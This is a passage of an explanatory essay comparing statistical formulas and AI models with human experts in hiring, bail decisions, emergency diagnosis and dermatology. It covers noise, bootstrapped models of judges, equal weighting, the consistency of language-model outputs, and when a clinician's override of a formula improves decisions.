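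The gap was wider in hiring. Kuncel and colleagues compared how well formulas and human judges predicted supervisors' ratings, promotion, success in training and students' grades from the same information. They had 25 samples from 17 studies, with a little over 2,000 workers on each side of the comparison. Formulas improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%. The judges did worse even when they were experts who knew the job and the organisation.

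This 50% can't be compared directly with the 10% that Grove, Zald and colleagues found, because the two figures measure different things. Kuncel and colleagues compared correlations between the predictions and later performance. A rise in correlation from 0.2 to 0.3 would count as a 50% improvement, but the better predictions would still account for only 9% of the variation in performance, up from 4%. An improvement like that is valuable to an employer who hires hundreds of people a year, even though either prediction would often be wrong about an individual applicant.

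The hiring data also leave out how rejected applicants would have performed, since employers only record the performance of people they hired. Those people are more alike than the applicants were, which weakens any correlation between their scores and their performance. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to correct for this and think it may have made the difference between the methods look smaller than it is. It could also have made the difference look larger. If a panel's overall impression decided who got the job, everyone hired had made a good impression, and the panel's ratings would lose more of their spread than the formula's scores.

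### Doctors with the patient in front of them

Sanders and colleagues tested the complaint about missing information more directly, because the doctors in their studies were assessing real patients. The 31 studies tested 25 rules across 13 conditions, including clots, broken ankles, sore throats and appendicitis. All the rules came from statistical analysis and had to be tested on patients other than those used to develop them. Sanders and colleagues judged each method by how many patients it cleared of disease and how few of those patients actually had it.

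Of 41 comparisons between a rule and a doctor's judgment alone, 33 found a similar rate of missed diagnoses. In those 33, the rule raised fewer false alarms in 7, about as many in 16 and more in 10. The rule missed more diagnoses than the doctors in 6 comparisons and fewer in 2, but it raised more false alarms in both of those, so it never beat the doctors on both measures. Five other comparisons tested a rule against doctors who could use the rule and override it. The rule alone missed about as many diagnoses in three and more in two.

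Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences to thresholds. The developers of a rule often want to miss almost nobody, so they set a low cut-off and accept many false alarms. A doctor's threshold is implicit and varies with the question. Doctors will say yes less often to "Is this ankle broken?" than to "Would you X-ray it?", and different studies used different questions. In the studies of lung clots, the researchers chose the cut-off themselves, counting a doctor's probability estimate as a yes at 15% in some studies and 20% in others.

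The ankle studies show how far an artificial setting can distort the result. In two of the three, doctors called for fewer X-rays than the Ottawa ankle rules, a checklist for deciding who needs one. This suggested that the rules were wasteful, but the doctors probably knew that the patient would get an X-ray anyway or that they could order one later, so deciding against one carried little risk. In a randomised trial in French hospitals, where the decision was real, emergency doctors sent 99.6% of patients for X-rays, compared with 79% under the rules, which spared about a fifth of patients an X-ray.

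Some of the other flaws favoured the rules. Researchers often calculated a rule's result afterwards from stored data, possibly knowing who had turned out to be ill. Other flaws may have favoured the doctors, who often filled in a structured form that prompted them to look for the right signs. Because there were biases in both directions and only one study for many of the conditions, the review can't establish that rules and doctors are equally good. But it undermines the assumption that the formulas' advantage in psychology and hiring extends to diagnosing patients.

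The difference between the reviews makes more sense given the tasks they studied. Kuncel and colleagues' judges predicted a stranger's performance from the same test scores and interview notes that the formula used. The doctors had examined their patients, were diagnosing a condition already present, and were compared with a short checklist. Only one of the 31 studies concerned heart attacks and related conditions, so the totals offer little guidance to the hospital with the chest-pain score, which needs its own comparison.

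### When the outcome is missing for some of the cases

A hospital can phone every chest-pain patient after a month, including those it sent home, although treating those it admitted will have prevented some of the heart attacks it is trying to count. A court has a worse problem because it finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him. This problem, called selective labels, affects any comparison between judges and an algorithm.

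Suppose that judges release 70 of 100 defendants with the same record and that 14 of the 70 miss court, which is a rate of 20%. For all 100, the rate could be as low as 14%, if none of the other 30 would have missed court, or as high as 44%, if all of them would have. In general,

P(miss) = P(miss | released) × P(released) + P(miss | detained) × P(detained),

and the records contain no estimate of P(miss | detained). Assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same file is risky. If judges notice something in the courtroom that no file mentions, the people they detain may be more dangerous than their files suggest, and a program trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk.

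Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using differences in how lenient judges are. In their data on New York City arrests between 2008 and 2013, judges working in the same courthouse at similar times received much the same mix of defendants, more or less at random, but released different shares of them.

In an invented example of the method, two judges each get 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The strict judge's ten extra detentions prevent three missed dates. To compare the program with the strict judge, we detain, on paper, the ten highest-scoring defendants among the 90 the lenient judge released. All ten were actually released, so their court attendance is on record and nobody has to guess how a detained defendant would have behaved. If six of the ten missed court,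 the program would have released as many people as the strict judge, with 12 missed dates instead of 15.

In the New York data, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the program could have matched the strict judges' reduction in missed court dates with about half as many extra detentions. Strict judges did not simply detain the next-riskiest defendants. Judges as a group also released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

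This test depends mainly on the judges receiving comparable cases. It tests the judge and the program together, because a lenient judge has already detained the ten defendants he considered worst before the program chooses. It also can't show what would happen if a program released people whom even lenient judges detain.

To estimate the effect of replacing the judges altogether, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in the missing outcomes, so they assumed that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. The 40% cut in detention mentioned earlier (41.9% at most) depends on that assumption. A court could instead keep detention at the same level and cut crime by up to 24.7%. The gains shrank but did not disappear when the researchers assumed that detained defendants were riskier than their records suggested. "Crime" in these figures mostly means missing a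 court date, since New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight.

The judges may also have seemed mistaken because they were pursuing other aims. A judge might care more about violence than about missed hearings, or might want to avoid jailing a disproportionate number of Black defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues checked both possibilities and found that the program could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and also reduce racial disparities. They couldn't check aims that the data didn't record, such as keeping a parent at home. So the comparison based on lenient judges is good evidence that judges rank defendants badly by flight risk, but the 41.9% is better read as an upper estimate than as a forecast.

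Economists have since developed other methods for handling the same gap in bail data. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses one to look for discrimination by the algorithm itself. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies whether judges' overrides make decisions more accurate.

### A language model in the emergency department

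In April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published a comparison in which the algorithm read the medical notes as staff had written them. The algorithm was o1, a language model that OpenAI had released in December 2024. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1 and two senior doctors the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital and asked each for up to five possible diagnoses. They did this for three points in every patient's visit, using only the information available by then. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who or what had produced them. These are the shares of lists that included the right diagnosis or something very close to it:

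| Point in the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, while the two doctors were right about 42 and 38. By the time of admission, its lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two patients. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two assessment points.

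By the standards of this field, it was a good test. Both sides had the same patients and the same text, and the blinding worked, since one scorer answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes the method in more detail. The two scorers had also determined each patient's true diagnosis by reading the whole record, including later visits. They could have got some diagnoses wrong, but they couldn't deliberately favour one side because they didn't know whose list they were marking.

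The doctors, however, were specialists in internal medicine reading about patients they had never met. Other clinicians had written much of the text, including the triage nurse's presumptive diagnosis, the emergency doctor's reasoning, and the ward team's assessment and plan at admission. The test therefore measured how well o1 and the two doctors combined facts that other clinicians had already collected and partly interpreted. It did not measure how o1 would do with a patient and no notes. Brodeur and colleagues stress that o1 and the doctors worked from text alone and could not look at scans or see whether a patient was in distress.

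All 76 patients in the study by Brodeur and colleagues had been admitted to hospital, but a score for deciding who can go home has to be tested on people who went home as well. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release that described the task as making emergency room decisions, when the model was listing diagnoses as a second opinion. Brodeur and colleagues agree that emergency doctors often focus more on deciding how urgent a case is and where the patient should go next than on finding the exact diagnosis.

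A more striking result from the same paper calls for more caution. On five written cases about how to manage a patient, an early version of o1 had a median score of 89%, while doctors using conventional resources had a median of 34%. A critic writing as allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the marking scheme mostly awarded points for each item mentioned and deducted none for unnecessary tests. One question offered 19 points across 22 items, with an abdominal scan worth as much as asking whether the patient could afford food. A program that lists everything scores well under this scheme, but a doctor who ordered everything would harm patients and waste money. The doctors' scores also came from an earlier study that used the same cases.

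These objections are much weaker against the emergency test, where the lists were limited to five diagnoses and the doctors took part in the same experiment. On two of the paper's other measures, o1 was not significantly better than doctors. One measured how well they listed the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss, and the other used six diagnostic cases that had never been made public and so could not have been in o1's training data.

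With only 76 patients, Brodeur and colleagues couldn't say much about where the model fails. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, notes that its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients or people who don't speak English. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, doubted that it would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. But o1 was already out of date when the paper appeared, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well.

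### Experienced dermatologists and image models

In June 2026, Julien Anriot and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Dermatology* in which experienced doctors outperformed AI systems at diagnosing skin lesions. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, 652 physicians took tests drawn from 1,117 cases. Each case included an ordinary photograph, a magnified image from a dermatoscope, and some facts about the patient. The physicians and three AI systems chose among nine diagnostic categories. Two of the systems were versions of PanDerm, a large model trained on many kinds of skin image.

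| Who or what made the diagnosis | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Physicians with over 10 years' experience of dermoscopy | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, magnified images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with ordinary photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| An older image-recognition program | 56.7% |

Accuracy rose by 15 points between the least and the most experienced physicians, whereas Grove, Zald and colleagues had found that the formulas' advantage was about the same at every level of experience. One possible reason for the difference is that dermatologists often learn from a biopsy whether they were right, while a psychologist who predicts how a client will behave in five years may never find out.

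PanDerm did better than the physicians on the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of cancers caught and the share of benign lesions cleared, was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians. It cleared 94% of benign lesions, and the physicians cleared 65%. PanDerm's two figures imply that it caught only about 70% of the cancers. The same arithmetic gives 65% for the physicians, but they reportedly caught more cancers than the AI, so the published averages may have been calculated in different ways. The most experienced dermatologists caught the largest share of cancers of any group.

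Part of this is a difference in thresholds, since a dermatologist who fears missing a melanoma will call many harmless moles suspicious. But PanDerm also ranked the lesions better, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.78 for the physicians' consensus, and AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

A language model beat senior doctors in Boston while an image model, PanDerm, lost to them in France, probably because of the material each had to work with. In Boston, nurses and doctors had already described the patient in sentences, which language models handle best. PanDerm had to work from pictures, and it did worse when given more of them. According to Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Anriot and colleagues' explanation is partly that the ordinary photographs were more complicated than the images PanDerm had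 learned from. Both versions of PanDerm also missed some melanomas of a type found on palms and soles, which was apparently rare in the training data.

The choice of cases added to this. Brodeur and colleagues picked patients at random from those admitted over two weeks, while the skin cases deliberately included many rare and atypical lesions, which are the least common in a program's training data. In 2022, Combalia, Rotemberg and colleagues had warned in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* that earlier contests in which AI beat dermatologists hadn't properly tested diseases missing from the training images. A set weighted towards hard cases is good for finding a program's weak points, but it can't show how accurate the program would be in a clinic where most moles are ordinary. The scoring also differed, because one right answer among five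 was enough in Boston, while the dermatologists and PanDerm had to choose a single category.

The choice of doctors for comparison may matter as much as any of this. If Anriot and colleagues had reported only the average physician, PanDerm would have scored six points higher, and the headlines would have resembled those about o1. Brodeur and colleagues had two doctors in their emergency test. Their scores differed by 5 to 9 points, and neither was a specialist in emergency medicine. A clinic has much more reason to be interested in PanDerm's 72.2% if a first-year trainee would otherwise examine the mole than if it has a dermatologist with 15 years' experience.

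## Why consistency makes formulas accurate

Dawes, Faust and Meehl write in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993) that in the great majority of studies comparing experts with formulas, the experts had every fact the formula used, and sometimes more. The formulas' greater accuracy must therefore come mostly from how they combine the facts. Much of it comes from consistency, which means giving the same answer to the same case every time.

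A points table gives the man with chest pain 12% no matter who adds up the points or when. His doctor might estimate 8% one day and 15% another, and a colleague with the same file might say 20%. Researchers call this noise, meaning unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, between people or within one person over time.

Random variation in a person's judgments makes them less accurate, and *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) explains why. A clinician "has his days". He gets bored, tired, ill or distracted, and rates an identical file differently from one day to the next. That variation has no connection with the patient, so it can't help predict the patient's outcome. Consistency alone isn't enough, since a score that gave every patient 12% would be perfectly consistent but useless. Goldberg wanted to know whether anyone could remove the variation and keep the clinician's way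 of weighing the facts.

### How noisy professionals are

The direct way to measure noise in a professional's judgments is to give them the same cases twice. Goldberg mentions a study in which J. K. Cooke had six experts predict college students' adjustment from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. When the experts repeated the task, the average of their predictions was more stable than any single expert's.

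Goldberg's own figures come from ratings that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists each rated the same 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on 11 MMPI scales. Other staff had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings. On average, the sum and the ratings correlated at 0.77, where 1 would mean that the psychologist had applied the same weights to every patient.

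Squaring 0.77 gives 0.59, so roughly 40% of the variation in a typical psychologist's ratings did not follow from any fixed weighting of the scores. Some of that 40% could be skill, since a psychologist might reasonably read a high score on one scale differently when another score is low. But earlier research had found that weighted sums of scores usually predict a clinician's ratings about as well as possible given the clinician's own reliability, which suggests that most of the 40% was noise.

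The psychologists also disagreed with one another. Suppose that *m* people make equally spread-out predictions, which correlate *r* with the outcome and *c* with each other. The average of their predictions then correlates with the outcome at

*r* × √(*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*c*)).

A typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35. Those two figures imply a *c* of about 0.6, so two psychologists looking at the same 11 numbers agreed only moderately, and a patient's rating depended partly on which psychologist read his scores.

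### The lens model equation

In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgment with what he called the lens model. A person can't observe the outcome in advance, only a set of cues, such as age or a blood result, that are more or less closely related to it. Researchers fit two weighted sums to the same cues, one that predicts the outcome and one that predicts the person's judgments. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them, which Ledyard Tucker published in 1964:

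achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²).

- Achievement is the correlation between the person's judgments and the actual outcomes.
- Re is how predictable the outcome is from a weighted sum of the cues.
- Rs is how consistently the person uses the cues, measured as Goldberg measured it.
- G is the match between the two weighted sums. It is high if the person gives weight to the cues that matter.
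- C is the match between what the two sums leave out. It is above zero if the person's departures from his own weights tend to be in the right direction.

Suppose a doctor predicts heart attacks with Re at 0.7, Rs at 0.8 and G at 0.9 (these figures are invented). If C is zero, her achievement is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.50. The weighted sum that imitates her applies her weights without variation, so its Rs is 1 and its achievement is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The sum predicts heart attacks better than the doctor does, even though it was fitted only to her predictions, without data on who had heart attacks.

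The doctor can close the gap if her departures from the weights are good enough. The two square roots are 0.71 and 0.60, so every 0.1 of C adds about 0.043 to her achievement. She needs another 0.126, so C must be about 0.29. A doctor might reach that by using contextual information or by noticing combinations of facts that a weighted sum can't represent, but whether professionals usually do is an empirical question.

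### Replacing experts with models of themselves

Researchers call this replacement "bootstrapping," which is unrelated to bootstrapping in statistics. The method is attractive because it requires no record of outcomes. In one of Goldberg's examples, a suicide-prevention centre only occasionally learns what happened to its callers. It could still ask an experienced psychologist to rate a few hundred calls, fit weights to those ratings and use the weights to rate later calls.

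Goldberg tested the idea on the 29 psychologists, whose patients did have recorded diagnoses. Of the models, 86% predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated, though the average correlation rose only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31. When he built each model from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the others, 72% of the models still did better than their psychologists. By the lens model equation, a typical psychologist needed a C of about 0.13 to match his model, but he had 0.08. The models' success is more impressive because Meehl had chosen the task as a hard one for weighted sums, since psychologists believed that the difference between psychosis and neurosis lay in patterns across the scales.

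The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, higher than both the typical model and a model built from those averaged ratings, which scored 0.33. Averaging had already raised consistency from 0.77 to 0.89, which left less noise for a model to remove, and the model also discarded some valid information. A hospital can't have 29 psychologists read every file, but a second or third opinion uses the same principle.

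Other studies mostly agree with Goldberg's. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concluded that modelling a judge improves predictions "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions." *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reviewed eleven comparisons from psychology, education, personnel, marketing and finance. The models were more accurate than the judges in eight, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one.

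Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 78 papers covering 259 tasks (249 in the published version, *Determinants of linear judgment*, 2008) and almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' average achievement was 0.55, and models of the judges would have reached 0.64. Consistency (Rs) averaged 0.80, and unmodeled knowledge (C) averaged only 0.05. At these averages, judges would have needed a C of roughly 0.35 to match their models.

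That comparison overstates the models' advantage. About four-fifths of the tasks took place in laboratories, where the experimenter had often generated the outcomes from the cues, so there was little else for a person to know. When an experimental paper reported no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed that it was zero. The gap was much narrower in tasks with expert judges, where C averaged 0.17 and, by the same rough calculation, the experts needed about 0.23. C was also higher when people had to find or infer the cues themselves than when an experimenter supplied them. These figures suggest that Dawes, Faust and Meehl went too far when they wrote that the part of judgment outside the weighted sum is consistently unrelated to accuracy.

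*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) included only tasks that resembled real decisions and left out studies in which people received feedback. Models still beat judges overall, particularly when the outcome was objective, such as bankruptcy, rather than another person's opinion or a test score. The differences in individual studies were often small and sometimes favoured the judges. A model of nine nuclear medicine physicians estimating heart disease scored 0.07 higher than the physicians did, but models of insurance managers predicting which salesmen would succeed scored 0.08 lower than the managers. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that expertise affected the result, whereas Karelaia and Hogarth had found that models had a smaller advantage over more experienced judges. Professionals therefore can't assume that experience exempts them from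 the general pattern, though institutions also can't assume that a model of their best expert will beat that expert.

People can also become more consistent without a formula. In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, practice on about 100 cases raised the product of G and Rs by 0.20 on average. The gain was larger when people were told how the cues related to the outcome, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that it was larger when people learned only how each case turned out. If this holds on a hospital ward, telling doctors which facts predict a heart attack would help them more than telling them last month's results.

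### Equal weights and random weights

Goldberg's explanation is that a model keeps the expert's good policy and removes the noise. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, saw that this explanation needed another test. If the model is accurate because of the expert's policy, the expert's weights should predict better than random weights.

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each of several prediction tasks. They fixed only the signs, so that a higher test score, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every fact the same weight. These are the correlations with the actual outcomes:

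| Outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
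| Value of an ellipse in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and the equal weights did better than both. The judges' weights therefore contributed little beyond the right signs. For the faculty ratings, the judges' weights look worse than random ones, but the judges' figure is based on only 23 students.

More recent evidence from hiring supports this. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) compared experts' hiring judgments with several weighting schemes in three datasets covering 847 people. Random weights reliably beat the experts if the same weights were applied to every candidate. In two of the three datasets, the experts' accuracy was within the range produced by completely random weighting.

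Dawes explains his result by what he calls a flat maximum, meaning that weights near the best ones produce almost the same predictions. Suppose X and Y are two unrelated facts on the same scale. One formula counts Y twice as heavily as X, and another counts X twice as heavily as Y. The two totals still correlate at 0.80. If the facts tend to rise and fall together, as school grades and test scores do, the totals agree even more closely.

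Equal weights beat the average random set for the same reason that 29 psychologists together beat a typical one. Each random set is a noisy predictor, and averaging many of them produces equal weights. Equal weights can also beat regression, which finds the best weights for past cases but needs many cases to do so reliably. Dawes says it needs 15 or 20 for every predictor in the formula. The invented employer with 10 predictors and 60 employees had only six per predictor, and would probably have done better to put the predictors on a common scale and add them up.

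With 861 patients, regression beat a formula that weighted all 11 MMPI scales equally, 0.46 to 0.34. But much of the difference came from the choice of scales. An earlier formula of Goldberg's, which adds three of the scales and subtracts two, all with the same weight, reached 0.44. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that predicting well takes only choosing the right facts and knowing how to add them up. Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing which facts matter and turning them into ratings, but bad at combining facts as different as a test score and a letter of recommendation.

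His result requires someone to put the facts on a common scale first, because adding a grade average of 3.7 to a test score of 680 would in effect ignore the grades. A higher value of each fact also has to be always a good sign or always a bad one, whatever the other facts are. Raw body temperature fails this condition, since a very low temperature can be as bad a sign as a very high one. A doctor would first have to recode it as the distance from normal.

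How researchers code the facts can reverse a result. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified about 74% of the firms correctly, models of the officers classified about 72% correctly, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. But when Goldberg rescaled the ratios, several of which had a few extreme values, 72% of the models beat their officers. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly. The loan officers are therefore a doubtful exception to the general pattern, but their results show that people can beat a badly coded formula.

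Another limit, which matters more to a hospital, is that all of these correlations measure only how well a method ranks people. Critics objected that the results ignored how much harm different errors do. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a set of candidates, for which a ranking is enough. That is a good answer for a university with 20 places, but it doesn't help the man with chest pain, who isn't competing for a bed. His doctors need to know whether his risk is above 10%, and the hospital would need records of past patients to turn an equally weighted sum into a probability.

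### What consistency costs

A model of an expert's judgments reproduces both his knowledge and his misconceptions. In 1972 Hillel Einhorn studied pathologists who rated nine features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, and also rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. The overall ratings hardly predicted how long the patients survived. A model of those ratings did no better, and Kaufmann and Wittmann list it as 0.01 worse than the pathologists. But when Einhorn fitted weights to the survival times, the same nine features had modest predictive value. The pathologists had rated useful features but combined them badly, so combining them the same way more consistently didn't improve the predictions.

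A formula can also be more accurate than doctors on average and still treat one type of patient much worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that patients with diabetes and vague symptoms have a true risk of 12%. Doctors' estimates for them average 12%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, while the formula gives all of them 7%. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, which is 36 for the doctors and 25 for the formula, so the formula is better by this measure. But with a threshold of 10%, the formula sends all of these patients home, while the doctors keep about 63% of them.

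The problem grows when many institutions use the same formula. If five employers each wrongly reject one in five good applicants, and their errors are independent, all five will reject about 3 good applicants in 10,000. If they use the same formula on the same facts, all five will reject 2,000 in 10,000. Each employer is equally accurate in both cases, and none could detect the difference from its own records. Real recruiters fall between these extremes because they share prejudices and read the same CVs, but their disagreements still give a misjudged applicant another chance. Epic's sepsis tool ran in hundreds of hospitals, so if it missed a kind of patient in one hospital, similar patients were probably at risk in many others.

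Noise is a poor safeguard against this, since it rescues some people and harms others at random. Institutions would do better to use formulas with different facts or training data, or to offer a second assessment by another method. A consistent error is also easier to find and correct than a scattered one. Someone can find the pattern by checking outcomes for each type of patient, and changing one number in the formula corrects the error for everybody.

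### Whether language models are consistent

Language models share this consistency only if their operators take steps to ensure it. Operators commonly run them with some randomness in word choice, which makes a model's estimates for the same case vary, as a doctor's do.

An operator can reduce or remove this randomness, which makes the model's answers more repeatable but not more accurate. Suppose a model's estimates for the man with chest pain range from 6% to 18% and average 12%. With the randomness removed, the model might give 7% every time. The hospital would then send him home, with no sign that the estimate had been unstable.

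Repeatability also differs from Rs, which measures whether the same facts get the same weight in different cases. Two patients may have the same age, heart tracing and blood result, but one nurse writes "pain has resolved" and another writes "now pain-free." If the model gives the two patients different risks, it is using the facts inconsistently, even if it gives each patient the same risk every time it is run.

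Averaging deals with random variation better than fixing the output. The hospital could run the model on the original notes and on several rewordings, then take the mean. The formula for averaging psychologists' judgments gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If ten runs correlate 0.6 with each other, their average will correlate with the outcome about 25% more strongly than a single run does. If they correlate 0.9, the gain is only about 5%. Averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share, such as a wrong belief about how heart attacks present in women. Adding a second model would help with such an error only if the second model didn't share it.

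The hospital can measure the noise before it relies on the model. It could take 200 old cases, submit each one twice unchanged and once reworded by a clerk, and count how many patients cross the 10% threshold between submissions. It could also give some of the same cases to its doctors twice to see whether the model is noisier than they are. If it is, the hospital could use the model only to extract facts from the notes and have a fixed formula combine them. Wording could then change a patient's estimated risk only by changing the extracted facts, which a nurse can check against the notes.

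## When a person's knowledge of a case should override the formula

A formula's consistency becomes a weakness when the formula leaves out a decisive fact about the case. Meehl gave the best-known example in his 1954 book and developed it in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* In the example, a sociologist uses an equation to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema on a particular night from facts such as his age and academic field. The equation gives Professor X a 90% probability of going. Then X's doctor mentions that X has just broken his leg. Any sensible sociologist would then lower the estimate.

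### What a good override needs

Broken legs are missing from the equation because they are rare. If nobody in the sociologist's sample had one, no statistical method could have estimated how much weight to give it. He can still use the fact, because he knows from ordinary life that people with serious leg injuries tend to stay at home. An X-ray can confirm the injury. The injury is almost enough by itself to predict that the person will stay at home, and no other variable in the equation already accounts for it.

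A good override needs a fact that is rare, verifiable, almost decisive and absent from the formula. Suppose the man with chest pain had scored only 4%, so that hospital policy was to send him home. His doctor then finds a report from another hospital, dated last week, showing that one of his main coronary arteries is almost completely blocked. She should keep him in, and any colleague who reads the report would agree.

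His kidney disease might explain the raised blood marker, but it is a weaker reason for sending him home. His doctor can verify it, but it is common among emergency patients and doesn't rule out a heart attack. The hospital would do better to add kidney disease to the formula than to let each doctor decide how much to lower the score for it.

Ordinary hunches usually fail every one of these tests. For example, a judge might detain a defendant for seeming unreliable. Judges form that impression every day, so someone could record it and test whether it predicts anything. Another judge in the same room might not share it, and at best it is a weak sign of whether the defendant will return for trial. If the impression is based partly on the defendant's missed hearings, the score has already counted those. In 1957, Meehl advised overriding the formula when the situation is as clear as a broken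 leg, and otherwise very rarely.

A language model that reads the whole file may already have taken a rare fact into account, which a points table can't do. Before overriding the model because of the blocked artery, the doctor should check whether the report was in the file. If it was, she can remove it, run the model again and see whether the estimate changes.

Meehl already had some evidence that people override formulas too freely. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a collection of excerpts from his book, includes his account of a study by Melton in which fourteen counsellors interviewed 543 new university students for 45 minutes to an hour each and predicted their grades. When counsellors knew what a two-variable formula had predicted, their changes tended to make the predictions less accurate, though the difference was only borderline significant. The formula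 did help the weaker counsellors, who predicted as well as the good ones once they could use it.

### The break-even rule

Suppose there are only two options and the two kinds of error are equally bad. Overriding a wrong recommendation corrects an error, and overriding a right one creates an error. If a person overrides *n* recommendations, and a share *w* of them were wrong, the number of correct decisions changes by

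*nw* − *n*(1 − *w*) = *n*(2*w* − 1).

This is positive only when *w* is above one half, so overriding helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrides.

In an invented example, a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor overrides it in 75. Fifteen of these are true exceptions that the formula got wrong. The other 60 are ordinary cases, 48 of which the formula got right. Her overrides correct 15 errors in the exceptions and 12 in the ordinary cases, but they introduce 48 new ones, so the number of correct decisions falls to 779. If she had overridden only the 15 exceptions, it would have risen to 815.

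The doctor had real knowledge, but she still made the decisions worse. Each ordinary override reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.6 on average, because the formula is right in 80% of such cases and wrong in 20%, so just 25 of them cancel the benefit of the 15 exceptions. She may not notice, since a patient with a blocked artery is easier to remember than one who spent an unnecessary night on the ward.

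The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as formulas improve. When a formula is right 80% of the time, the odds in an ordinary case are 4 to 1 in its favour, so a new fact justifies an override only if it is more than four times as common among the cases the formula gets wrong as among the cases it gets right. When a formula is right 95% of the time, the fact has to be more than 19 times as common. A doctor whose hospital replaces an old score with a much better one should therefore override less often, even if she knows as much about her patients as before.

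### When one error is worse than the other

If one kind of error is worse than the other, the break-even share shifts accordingly, just as the decision threshold does. When a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary stay, overriding the formula to keep a patient is worthwhile if more than 10% of such patients would have had a heart attack, but overriding it to send a patient home is worthwhile only if more than 90% of such patients would have been fine.

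With errors weighted this way, the doctor's 75 overrides could have either reduced harm or increased it. If all of them kept patients whom the formula would have sent home, she prevented 27 misses and caused 48 false alarms, which reduced harm by a net 195 units. If all of them sent home patients whom the formula would have kept, she prevented 27 false alarms and caused 48 misses, which increased harm by a net 405 units.

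However, the saving of 195 units doesn't prove that she is skilled. Of the 60 ordinary patients she kept, 12 had heart attacks, a rate of 20%, which is twice the threshold. A well-calibrated formula with the right threshold would not have sent such a group home. The hospital should correct the formula or its threshold for everybody instead of relying on one doctor's caution.

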